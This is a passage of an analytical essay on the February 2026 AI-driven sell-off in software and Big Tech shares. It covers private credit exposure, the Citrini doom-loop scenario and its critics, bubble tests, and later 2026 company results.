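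Oracle combines the same two businesses. Hazeltree's *Hedge Funds Short Enterprise Software Stocks Amid AI SaaS-pocalypse* (2026) reports that Oracle was the large American company hedge funds shorted most often in February, followed by Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. Nebius is not a software company of the kind that AI threatens, so some of the short selling was evidently a bet against AI infrastructure.

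### Where the money went

Hedge funds sold shares worldwide in the week to 19 February at the fastest rate since the tariff turmoil of April 2025. Hedgeweek reported that they were net sellers in seven of 11 sectors, financial companies most of all, and net buyers of energy, health care and consumer staples such as food. The BIS found that banks, energy, industrial companies, staples and materials led the American market over the winter, and that smaller companies did better than Big Tech. Money also moved into European and emerging-market funds.

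Some of the money stayed in AI. Chessum described investors moving from software to makers of chips and memory. Choe reported that the data-centre owner Equinix rose 10.4% on 12 February, one of the month's worst days, on strong forecasts even though its latest results had disappointed. Walmart gained 3.8% the same day and did more than any other company to support the S&P 500.

The BIS found that the volatility of individual shares rose far more than that of the index. This can happen when shares become less correlated, because more of their movements cancel out in the index. If an index contains many shares of equal weight, each with volatility σ and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, its volatility is roughly σ√ρ. With σ at 30% and ρ at 0.36, it is 18%. If σ rises to 40% while ρ falls to 0.2, the index's volatility is still about 18%.

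SimCorp's *Equity Risk Monitor Highlights* (2026) found that in many markets individual shares had been growing more volatile for months, but lower correlations between them had kept index risk low. Forced selling usually raises correlations, because funds that have to raise cash sell whatever they can, and good and bad companies fall together.

Another measure, a model by Jordi Visser of 22V Research designed to detect when markets are becoming more interconnected, suggested more strain. According to Deep News, it had produced about one warning a month over the previous two years, but more than a dozen in less than two months of 2026. The findings are compatible if individual shares were moving apart while shares as a group were moving together with metals and other assets, as they did on 12 February.

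### Private credit

Private credit funds had lent heavily to the companies that investors now doubted, whose subscription revenue had seemed dependable enough to borrow against. According to the BIS, the funds' loans to SaaS companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19% of all direct loans. A third of private credit funds had made such loans.

Lenders get paid before shareholders, so a software company's value can fall a lot without lenders losing money. Loans become risky when the company has borrowed most of what it is worth or has to renew its debt while lenders are nervous.

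Private loans rarely change hands, so few prices show what investors think of them. The BIS therefore looked at BDCs, the listed funds that publish their holdings. They make about a fifth of direct loans in the United States, and more than 15% of their lending in 2025 went to SaaS companies. Their shares fell by about 10% on average between October and February, and traded at a growing discount to the stated value of their loans. BDCs with above-average exposure to software did about 5 percentage points worse than the others.

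Software explains only part of that decline, since BDCs with little exposure to it fell as well. The decline also seems too large to come from software loans alone. Suppose a BDC borrows a dollar for every dollar of its shareholders' money and has 15% of its loans in software. A 10% loss for shareholders then equals 5% of the value of its loans. If software caused all of it, the software loans would have to lose a third of their value, which is a lot to expect before many borrowers have missed a payment.

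Withdrawals were a more immediate problem. Some private credit funds let investors take their money out at intervals, although the funds own loans that are hard to sell. Investors who leave early get cash and the rest are left with the loans the fund could not sell, so each investor has a reason to leave first. Blue Owl, a large manager of such funds, suspended withdrawals by individual investors from one of them in the week of 20 February, according to Lichtenberg.

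Suspending withdrawals protects a fund from having to sell loans at low prices, but it can make investors nervous about similar funds. On 23 February shares in the investment firms KKR and Blackstone were down 8% and 7%, and the *Stock Market Update* for the day linked their decline to Blue Owl's restrictions and to the software companies the two firms own. The BIS also reported growing withdrawals and restrictions at several funds. Restrictions that make investors nervous, and so lead to more withdrawals and more restrictions, do form a loop, though a fund that has suspended withdrawals no longer has to sell loans to pay investors who want to leave.

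Strategists at UBS, led by Matthew Mish, described how the damage could reach the hyperscalers. Choe reported that they expected AI to cause more defaults among companies with low credit ratings. Lenders might then charge all borrowers more, including the Big Tech companies that were borrowing to pay for AI. UBS thought that, in a less likely case, the effects could undercut capital spending and "ultimately the AI boom itself".

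The connection is plausible because private credit also finances data centres, often through separate companies that keep the debt off a hyperscaler's books. A fund that loses money on software loans, or has to hold cash for withdrawals, has less to lend for new data centres.

But this chain doesn't form a loop. If data centres become harder to finance, AI computing will be scarcer and more expensive, which gives software companies more time to adapt. The disruption fear should ease while shares in chipmakers and data-centre builders fall. For the selling to reinforce itself, the credit squeeze would have to stop software companies from renewing their own loans, which could happen without data centres being involved.

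### The Citrini scenario

The most complete version of a doom loop came from a blog post published on 22 February. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), written with the investor Alap Shah, takes the form of a memo from June 2028. Unemployment in the memo has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a high in October 2026. The loop has four steps:

1. AI gets better and cheaper, so companies lay off office workers.
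2. Those workers find lower-paid jobs or none, and spend less.
3. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue.
4. To protect their profits, these companies replace more staff with AI.

In an ordinary recession, falling sales would make companies cut their technology budgets. Citrini argues that AI spending is different because it replaces wages. Its example is a company that cuts staff spending from $100 million to $70 million and raises AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. The company's total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million while its AI budget quadruples.

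Software companies also lose many per-user subscriptions to the layoffs, so they cut their own staff and buy AI. Spending falls sharply because the people losing their jobs are well paid. Citrini assumes that a 2% drop in white-collar employment lowers discretionary spending by 3–4%.

In the memo's scenario, private credit funds then lose money on software companies, starting when the customer-service company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan. Life insurers, which had invested their customers' savings in such loans, have to raise money or sell assets. By 2028 lenders are questioning $13 trillion of mortgages, because borrowers with excellent credit records no longer have the salaries their loans depended on.

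There is little payback fear in the memo, where Nvidia reports record revenue and the hyperscalers keep spending $150–200 billion a quarter. Bank of America's strategists warned, as Lichtenberg reported, that mass layoffs would hurt the hyperscalers too, because these companies rely heavily on advertising to people with money to spend. Citrini mostly left out this connection.

Citrini Research called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and said the loops "have not begun", but share prices still reacted. On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%. The software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, according to *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026). American Express, which the memo named as the worst-hit card company, was down more than 7% during the day.

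Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". Investors also had other news to react to. President Trump had raised a new tariff from 10% to 15% over the weekend, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026), and Anthropic had published its COBOL post and a security tool. The post and the tool explain the falls in IBM and CrowdStrike better than Citrini's memo does. The fall in American Express is harder to explain without the memo.

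In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) doubted that the memo contained any news. He found it hard to believe that analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had never considered AI. DoorDash also fell, although its position depends more on its network of restaurants, drivers and customers than on software that a competitor could copy. Smith concluded that traders were frightened by the memo and sold the companies it named. Even if he is right, selling prompted by a memo is not the same as one fall causing the next.

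### Replies to Citrini

In the main reply, the large trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) argued that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, and that AI's ability to improve itself does not speed this up. Daily use of AI at work was stable in survey data, and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. These figures are evidence against an immediate collapse, but they do little to test the timeline in Citrini's memo, where unemployment claims surge in the second half of 2027.

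Citadel's accounting objection is stronger. Citrini describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. If measured output is rising, somebody must be buying it, whether consumers, companies, governments or foreigners, so spending cannot collapse at the same time. This doesn't rule out a recession in which output also falls, which the memo's scenario reaches in 2027.

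Citadel also identified a limit on how fast companies would automate. Rapid automation increases demand for computing, which pushes up its price until people are cheaper for some tasks. This limit depends on computing staying scarce, as *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026), a Citadel paper from April, argued it would. If the hyperscalers were building too much, as the payback fear supposes, cheap computing would weaken the limit, so wasted investment in data centres could make disruption worse.

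Brian Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* argues that Citrini's memo leaves out how much more people would buy once intelligence costs less. Albrecht accepts that economies sometimes spiral downwards, but regards this as an exception that needs a specific cause. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) predicts that people would spend eagerly on remarkable new products. This prediction is more convincing about people who own shares in AI companies than about people who have just lost their salaries.

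Two formal models help show where the two sides disagree. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) assumes that laid-off workers used to buy their own industry's products. In an example with numbers close to the paper's own, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The laid-off worker replaces 30% of the lost wages, which leaves them with $70 less income. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales.

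If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of the $35 in lost sales. It saves $70, so its net gain is $66.50, while the net gain for all ten together is only $35. Each further task is harder to automate, so the companies eventually stop. But because they automate in proportion to the net gain they each see, they automate 1.9 times (66.5/35) as much as would be best for their joint profits. All of them can foresee this, but none gains by automating less.

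This supports Citrini's claim that sensible decisions by each company can hurt them all, but it does not support the spiral. When competitors lay people off, a company's sales fall, but automating one more task still saves it $70 and costs it $3.50. The company has no new reason to automate, so step 4 of Citrini's loop is missing and g is zero. The model leaves out the possibility that a company short of cash might cut staff it would otherwise have kept.

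The basic model also assumes that each company's output is fixed. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) lets companies expand when AI lowers their costs, which keeps people employed. In its model, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment if customers barely respond to lower prices, but almost nothing if they respond strongly. Much of the argument over Citrini depends on how strongly customers respond, which nobody had measured for an economy full of AI agents.

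A milder version of Citrini's worry has a historical precedent. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the "Engels' pause" of the early Industrial Revolution, when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it as a possible parallel. Wages could similarly lag behind profits for decades without any spiral.

### Testing each link

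| Proposed link | Evidence by early March 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Falling shares attract more sellers | Hedge funds added to short positions in falling software shares | Observed, but nobody measured the effect on prices |
| Doubts about software hurt its lenders | BDCs with more software exposure fell further | Observed |
| Trouble at one fund causes withdrawals elsewhere | Withdrawals grew and several funds restricted them | Observed together, cause uncertain |
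| Nervous lenders push software companies into default | Loans to indebted companies became dearer and fewer | Higher cost observed, wave of defaults conjectured |
| Software losses cut off money for data centres | Spreads on hyperscalers' bonds reached a three-year high, but the companies could still borrow | Conjecture |
| Layoffs reduce consumer spending enough to cause more automation | Some companies blamed layoffs on AI, including Block, which cut nearly half its staff | Layoffs observed, the rest conjectured |

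The observed links were mostly short and within financial markets. None of the longer chains, through data-centre finance or consumer spending, had formed a complete loop. The BIS found that yields on both safe and risky corporate bonds were still close to government yields by historical standards. A general credit squeeze would have widened that gap. The strain was in private credit and in leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt.

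Share prices also recovered when a strong loop should have pushed them lower. On 24 February hedge funds' short positions in software were the largest since Goldman Sachs began tracking them in 2016. The S&P 500's software and services index had lost over 18% since the start of the year, but it rose more than 4% that week, according to Reuters' *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (2026). Large short positions can help a recovery because short sellers eventually have to buy the shares back.

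Doubts about software persisted after the recovery. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse* that hedge funds were still selling software shares and buying chipmakers in late May. "Rotation" describes this trading better than "doom loop", since much of the money that left software went to companies supplying its possible replacement, AI.

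## Whether the AI bubble was popping

Investors had been warning of an AI bubble for months before February 2026, and the sell-off led many to ask whether it had started to pop. Money moved from software companies to chipmakers, which doesn't look much like a collapse of enthusiasm for AI. But shares in Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest spenders on AI, also fell heavily. People also used "bubble" to describe different problems.

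### What counts as a bubble

A share is in a bubble when its price is higher than the company's expected cash flows justify. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, write this as p = f + b, where p is the price (strictly, its logarithm), f is the value that expected dividends justify, and b is the bubble. If people pay $150 for the share worth $125 in the earlier examples, the bubble is $25.

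Buyers may pay the extra $25 because they expect to sell the share for even more, but this works only while the bubble grows. A buyer who wants a 9% return on $150 needs $13.50 in the first year. The company provides $5 in cash, and the justified part of the price rises by 5%, or $6.25. The remaining $2.25 has to come from the bubble, which must therefore grow by 9% a year, faster than the company. Once buyers doubt that it will, they have no reason to pay more than $125, and the price can drop without any bad news about the company.

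Many people also call it a bubble when investors' forecasts are much too high. If investors sincerely expect growth of 5% and the company grows only 3%, they have paid $125 for a share worth $83. Under the strict definition this is not a bubble, because the price matched what they expected. Most of the argument in February was about this kind of mistake.

A fall in price alone doesn't show which of these happened. The drop from $150 to $125 when a bubble bursts looks like the drop from $125 to $83 when investors correct a forecast. Prices can even rise and fall relative to dividends when nobody has made a mistake. Chen and colleagues describe a new technology that speeds up dividend growth for some years. Investors expect this growth and pay more for each dollar of current dividends, then pay less again as the period of fast growth nears its end.

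### Which fear fits a burst bubble

Shares in software companies and insurance brokers fell because investors had come to expect more from AI. If hype about AI had been collapsing, investors would have lowered their estimates of what AI could do, and these shares should have risen because AI would threaten the companies less. At most, the disruption fear burst a bubble in software, whose shares had traded at 35 times forecast earnings in 2025.

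Gulf Times' *‘AI scare trade’ grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns* (2026) described the selling as "two fears wrapped up into one action", in a market that had until recently traded at "bubble-like valuations". It also cited a count by the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that the share of S&P 500 companies listing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% at the end of 2025. Companies don't usually warn shareholders about a technology they expect to fail. By "one action", Gulf Times meant selling everything linked to AI, which is too simple, because TSMC and Samsung gained value while software companies lost value.

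The payback fear fits a bubble better. If investors had counted on returns that the data centres could not earn, shares in the companies building them were overpriced. That could happen even if AI succeeds, just as companies overbuilt optical fibre in the 1990s even though the internet succeeded.

### A bubble in AI spending

Jeff Currie of Carlyle, who compared AI spending to the shale oil boom, told Celarier in early February that some AI-related companies were already spending close to 100% of their cash flow. Currie also thought Big Tech was copying the oil industry's habit of keeping debt on other companies' books. OpenAI had little debt itself, but its partners, including Oracle, had about $100 billion of debt from such arrangements.

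Howard Marks of Oaktree was uneasy about circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. According to Celarier, Goldman Sachs estimated that Nvidia would make 15% of the next year's sales this way.

Michael Burry, a hedge fund manager who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued that the hyperscalers were writing off their equipment too slowly. Nvidia brings out new chips every one to two years, which Burry said made the older ones obsolete. A company worth $2.5 trillion that reports a profit of $100 billion has a price/earnings ratio of 25. If it should have charged another $20 billion of depreciation, its profit was really $80 billion and its ratio about 31. Nvidia replied that its chips have a long useful life.

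Steve Eisman, who also bet against mortgages, still owned shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but was getting nervous about them. He had been reading Gary Marcus, a scientist who expected large language models to improve more slowly as they grew. Eisman thought that companies such as Microsoft would then buy fewer chips. This part of the case now looks weak because AI models kept improving quickly through 2026.

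These arguments were good reasons to worry about the spending, but they did not show that it was shrinking. The hyperscalers had just raised their budgets and reported more demand than they could meet. If the boom had been ending, the chipmakers that supply them should have been among the first to suffer, because they lose revenue as soon as a customer cancels an order. Nvidia's shares had fallen almost 10% since October, but TSMC's and Samsung's had risen since the start of the year. Investors were mainly marking down the companies that had to pay for the boom.

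Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, thought there was a bubble. He told Fortune that the market met three of four tests for one, as Lichtenberg reported. It had yet to meet the fourth, a flood of companies selling shares to the public for the first time.

### Sorting winners from losers

Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank saw the selling as a correction of the belief that almost every technology company would win. He wrote on 16 February that "a more realistic differentiation" within the sector was now spreading to the wider economy. Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus finance professor at the Wharton School, similarly thought investors were "asking the right questions" about how soon $200 billion budgets would pay off and whether companies could keep their advantages. He expected the leading companies to keep changing while the long-term case for AI stayed intact. Pringle reported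 both views.

Share prices partly support this account. Microsoft and Meta both announced large budgets on the same evening, but Microsoft's shares fell while Meta's rose.

But investors could hardly sort companies accurately when so little was known about them. Reid conceded that even by the end of 2026 there would not be enough evidence to identify the lasting winners and losers "with confidence". Reid also thought the selling in "old economy" sectors looked overdone. Gong's COBOL study and the fall in trucking shares suggest that much of the selling was indiscriminate.

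AI may have no lasting winners. Ed Yardeni, who runs an economic research firm, compared AI to "speed skating on ice". AI can write code, including code for new AI systems, so each generation of products can quickly make the previous one obsolete, and a company that looked like a winner in February might no longer be one a year later.

Reid's explanation is still the most convincing of the three main ones offered at the time, because it accounts for falls in both software and Big Tech stocks. It describes investors correcting their forecasts, so it doesn't require a bubble in the strict sense.

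### Too much pessimism

Jamie McGeever, a Reuters columnist, thought investors had replaced unjustified euphoria with unjustified fear. In The Star, McGeever described an "AI doom bubble" fed by viral posts that contained scenarios instead of data. A post by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, had 85 million views on X, and Citrini's had nearly 10 million. An optimistic reply to Citrini by the investor Michael Bloch got 1.1 million views and had little effect on share prices.

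McGeever's main evidence was valuation. American technology shares were trading at almost the same price/earnings ratio as consumer staples, based on forecast earnings for the next 12 months. Their premium over the S&P 500 was the smallest in nearly six years, and Walmart had a higher ratio than Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia.

Investors who paid the same price relative to earnings for both technology companies and makers of soap and cereal either expected technology profits to grow no faster than the others, or expected faster growth but wanted a higher return that offset it. Either is possible, but investors in a typical bubble pay much more relative to earnings.

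The weakness of this evidence is its reliance on one year's forecast earnings. The disruption fear concerned profits in the 2030s, and if AI destroys a software company's business by then, its shares can be expensive at any ordinary price-to-earnings ratio. Hyperscalers' 2026 earnings also included only a small part of the depreciation on that year's data centres. McGeever accepted that the fears were "not baseless" and that the low ratios might mean investors were now too frightened or had been too optimistic before, and concluded that it was "probably a bit of both".

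### What fund managers told Bank of America

In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, about 35% said in February that companies were overinvesting, the highest share in two decades of data (Henderson, 2026, *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High*). The bank surveyed 162 managers with $440 billion under management between 6 and 12 February. Mace News' *BofA Global Research Fund Manager Survey* (2026) gives larger totals of 190 managers and $512 billion, probably because some managers answered only the regional questions.

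Neither Henderson nor *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting* (Masoni, 2026) quotes the exact question, but both describe it as being about companies in general, so the answers were not only about AI. The 35% is probably a net figure, meaning the share who said companies were investing too much minus the share who said too little. Fortune (2025) reported the November 2025 result as a net 20%. If the 35% is also net, more than 35% may have said companies were investing too much. For example, 50% saying too much and 15% saying too little would give a net 35%.

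Lichtenberg wrote that investors had called companies overinvested for the first time in the survey's history. Fortune's earlier article contradicts this, because the November result was already positive, the first since August 2005. February's result was a record high.

Worry about a bubble had meanwhile become less common. In November, 45% of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, an unlikely event that would do great damage, according to Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets*. That share fell to 27% in January and 25% in February, when a bubble was still the most common answer, according to Mace News. When asked directly whether AI shares were in a bubble, 53% said yes in November, but by May only 40% said yes and 50% said no, according to *In It to Win It* (Hartnett and Shelekhin, 2026).

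The managers were also more optimistic in February than at any time since June 2021. Those who held more equities than their benchmark outnumbered those who held less by 48 percentage points, though for technology shares this margin had shrunk from 19 points to 5 in a month. They wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets before spending more, and 30% thought Big Tech's AI spending was the likeliest source of a credit crisis. The survey is good evidence that the payback fear was widespread, but managers who expected a general crash would not have held so many shares. It can't show whether the fear was justified, and prices already reflected much of what these managers thought.

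Bank of America's own strategists were gloomier. According to Lichtenberg, its American team expected an "AI air pocket" later in 2026, caused by overinvestment, rising borrowing costs for the hyperscalers and trouble in private credit. The phrase, borrowed from aviation, suggests a sharp fall and then a recovery.

The bank's European team thought chipmakers and other suppliers were the most vulnerable, because their share prices were at record highs relative to the market. It advised clients to hold a smaller proportion of semiconductor shares than in their benchmarks. Vivek Arya, the bank's chip analyst, had defended the same companies less than three weeks earlier. The European team also pointed out that share prices implied American productivity growth of nearly 3% a year, while the Congressional Budget Office expected AI to add only 0.1% a year over the next decade.

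Lichtenberg's article gives no size or month for the air pocket, so the forecast is hard to check. Chip shares first became more popular, and by May 73% of fund managers said that owning them was the most crowded trade in the market. AI shares then fell sharply in November, but a forecast this vague would have fitted many outcomes.

### Tests for explosive prices

Because a bubble has to grow faster than the company, economists look for prices that rise at an accelerating rate. In its simplest form, the test estimates

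xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + error

where xₜ is today's price, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's and μ is a constant. If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, and its past level doesn't help to predict its next change. If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to a normal level. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive, because the further it has moved from that level, the faster it moves away. At δ = 1.01, a price $10 above its normal level would be about $27 above it after 100 days.

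Researchers start with the early part of the data and repeat the estimate each time they add a day. They date the start of a bubble to when the evidence for an explosive price crosses a threshold and its end to when the evidence weakens.

Two papers from April 2026, both revised later, found no explosive episode in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index during the AI rally. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, improved a version of the test that can mistake a turbulent period for a bubble because it assumes constant volatility. With the improved test, they found no explosive episode in the index between 2020 and 2026, but they did find the dotcom bubble, which they dated from April 1995 to September 2000.

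Sarkar and Wells also tested 12 large companies connected with AI. The older test flagged 11 of them in 2022–2026, while theirs flagged six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and the memory maker Micron. TSMC's episode began in September 2025, and Alphabet's and Micron's began in October. All three were still going when the data ended. Nvidia's had ended by September 2024, although the paper gives two different sets of dates for it.

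Microsoft and Amazon, the biggest losers of February 2026, were not among the six explosive shares, and TSMC's shares were rising. This is fairly strong evidence that a bubble was not popping that month, because if one had been, the explosive shares should have fallen most.

The test is weaker evidence that the six companies were in bubbles, because it uses only prices. Sarkar and Wells link Alphabet's rise to better cloud results and Micron's to a shortage of advanced memory, which are both reasons to expect the companies to generate more cash.

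Chen and colleagues simulated markets with no bubble, in which a new technology temporarily raised dividend growth. Prices accelerated as the years of faster dividend growth approached. A standard bubble test, designed to give false alarms 5% of the time, gave a false alarm in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of price to dividends.

Their solution was to remove the part of the price that technology could explain:

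1. They estimated how the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq had moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents between 2006 and 2019.
2. They used this relationship to predict the index from 2020 to 2025.
3. They tested whether the gap between the actual and predicted index was explosive.

The test statistic was −0.28, far below the 1.81 needed for even weak evidence of a bubble. On average the index was about 17% lower than predicted. The standard test found no explosive episode in those years either, so the conclusion for the index doesn't depend on the adjustment. The adjusted test did find weak evidence of a bubble in the dotcom era, between December 1999 and March 2000.

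Results for individual companies are much less consistent. An earlier paper, *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025), found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in six of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, between December 2022 and January 2025. *From Innovation to Speculation*, by the same three authors, concluded that the exuberance was concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

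| Company | Basele and colleagues | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | Chen and colleagues, standard test | Chen and colleagues, adjusted for technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Bubble | Bubble | Bubble | None |
| Amazon | Bubble | None | None | None |
| Apple | None | None | None | Bubble |
| Meta | Bubble | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | Bubble | None | Bubble | None |
| Nvidia | Bubble | Bubble | Bubble | None |
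| Tesla | Bubble | None | Bubble | Bubble |

The four tests don't agree about any of the seven companies. Some of the differences arise because the tests cover different periods. Tesla's most obvious episode, for example, was in 2020–2021. Others come from the tests' methods, so a single test is a poor basis for saying that a particular share is in a bubble.

### What the tests leave open

The adjustment for technology is especially flawed for assessing the payback fear, because it treats investment in information technology as a reason for high share prices, while investors worried that much of this investment was wasteful. In the estimate for 2006–2019, each 1% rise in such investment is associated with a rise of about 2.1% in the predicted index. If companies increased this investment by 10% by buying servers that nobody needed, the Nasdaq's "justified" level would rise by more than 20%.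 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can raise their technology measures, and that finding no bubble does not prove there was no speculation. One of their alternative versions, which used nine measures instead of three, produced weak evidence of explosive prices.

The tests can also miss real bubbles. In simulations, Sarkar and Wells's method found between 64% and 98% of the bubbles built into the data, and it did worst when the bubble began late. A bubble in a few companies can go undetected in an index of thousands.

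Above all, neither paper tests whether the forecasts behind prices are right. If investors based prices on analysts' forecast of 17% yearly earnings growth, and that forecast was too optimistic, prices could be far too high without becoming explosive. A share that rises a steady 5% a year, then loses a third of its value when investors cut their growth forecast, would normally not trigger either test.

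## What later results showed about each fear

Company results can eventually show whether investors' forecasts were right, which statistical tests on prices can't do. Companies reported three more quarters of results between February and early December 2026. Software companies as a group were still growing, so the disruption fear had not yet come true for most of them. The payback fear had more support. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, although demand for AI computing was growing very quickly.

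### Software's fall and recovery

The rebound in software shares at the end of February did not last. The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% from late January to its April low, according to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. It began to recover in late June and then had its best quarter since the spring of 2020. On 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025, up 5% for the year.

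To undo a 26% loss, the index had to rise by 35%, and higher earnings forecasts for 2026 account for little of that. At the end of March analysts expected software earnings to grow by 13.8% in 2026, and by October they expected 20.6%. A company that earned $100 in 2025 would earn $120.60 instead of $113.80, which is 6% more. The rest of the recovery came from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings. In February they had paid less, even though MSCI found that analysts were raising their forecasts. Both the fall and the recovery mostly reflected changes in what investors expected for the years after 2026.

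Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir told Jose that the software collapse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. A slower decline is still possible. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expected the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies. If that happens, the damage will come from equipment that hyperscalers bought in 2026, and software earnings for that year are little help in predicting it.

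The recovery was also uneven. In late November, CrowdStrike was up 72% since the start of the year and Palo Alto Networks was up 89%, while Salesforce and Adobe were each down more than 30% and Intuit was down 58%, according to Herbert (2026), *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic. Microsoft, by far the largest company in the software index, had also recovered, so the index did better than many of its members.

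This split supports Jim Reid's explanation of the February sell-off, that investors were giving up the belief that almost every technology company would win. Lawrence Jamieson of Barclays told Herbert that investors had stopped seeing software as one threatened industry and were separating the lasting winners from the rest.

February's sellers have been wrong about CrowdStrike so far. Its shares fell more than 9% on 23 February as investors reacted to Anthropic's new security tool. Investors had considered that AI could do CrowdStrike's work but overlooked that it could also create more work for the company. AI made hacking easier, and companies spent more on protection.

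Shares in Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, fell 58%, which shows how severe the remaining fear was. The same fall would take the $125 share in the earlier example to about $52, its value if the company's annual cash flow shrank by half a percent a year forever.

Salesforce is harder to classify. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques et al., 2026) argued in August that AI systems would need the customer records that Salesforce holds. Annual revenue from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, had grown from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch. But Salesforce's shares were down about 20% for the year by then, and they later fell further. The paper also noted that pessimists no longer predicted the death of software companies. They now expected weaker pricing power and higher costs of winning customers, which would reduce profits even if few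 customers left.

### Insurance brokers and freight

Insurance brokers kept growing. *Gallagher's 5% organic growth looks modest* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Gallagher's organic growth, which excludes acquisitions, was 5% in the third quarter and that its adjusted earnings rose 25%. Its competitor Brown & Brown grew more slowly, but Recamara attributed this to falling insurance prices, not AI.

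Those prices matter because brokers often earn a percentage of the premium, so their commission falls when premiums fall, even if every client stays. Commercial insurance rates fell by 5% in the quarter (Rosanes, 2026, *Commercial rates fell 5% in Q3. Broker growth matched it. Not evenly*). New clients and demand from data centres made up for the fall, so the AI building boom was bringing business to companies whose shares had fallen in February because of AI.

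The investment bank TD Cowen expected brokers to keep growing at a mid-single-digit rate, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Brokers favored as P&C pricing splits along property-casualty lines*. Lucas (2026), in *The broker is not going anywhere*, pointed out that independent agents wrote 87.7% of American commercial premiums in 2025. That figure shows how much business newcomers would have to win, but it predates the ChatGPT insurance apps that alarmed investors.

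Brokers were also using AI themselves. Marsh, the largest, was shrinking its back office, partly by not replacing people who left, and planned to spend the savings on hiring more salespeople (Sellers, 2026, *Marsh looking to cut even more costs*). Marsh was keeping the savings for now, but its clients could still demand a share through lower fees.

Shares in the freight broker C.H. Robinson fell 15% in one day in February after the former karaoke company's white paper. Its third-quarter revenue rose 29.5% from a year earlier, to $5.36 billion, according to StockStory's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) reports upbeat Q3 2026* (2026). Profit is a better guide, because a freight broker's revenue includes money that it passes on to truckers and can be inflated by higher freight prices. Associated Press' *C.H. Robinson* (2025) reported net income of $163 million for the third quarter of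 2025, and dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026) reported $198 million a year later. That is a rise of 22%, with no sign that AI competitors were forcing down its margin.

Trucking and logistics shares had a worse month in July than in February, but not because of AI. A court decision put them on course for their biggest monthly fall in more than a year, according to Claims Journal's *Trucking Stocks Fall on Legal Risk in Worst Month Since Tariffs* (2026).

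### Third-quarter results at the big spenders

The hyperscalers' results for July to September are the best test of the payback fear so far. The figures below come from Fitzgerald and from Wang Xinlin's (2026) Chinese-language comparison of the companies' reports, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Growth in cloud revenue | Capital expenditure in the quarter | Free cash flow in the quarter | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
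|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39% | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | About $220 billion |
| Microsoft | 48% (Azure) | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | About $170 billion |
| Alphabet | 103% | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | Not applicable | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Planned spending for the year had risen from about $650 billion in February to $720–740 billion. That was nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet both expected to spend much more in 2027. The four companies' combined 12-month free cash flow had fallen 70% in a year, to $62 billion.

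Investors' reactions varied as much as they had in January. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft rose about 4% after hours and Amazon fell about 7%. Alphabet fell almost 13% on 29 October, the worst day in its history, and lost about $500 billion of market value.

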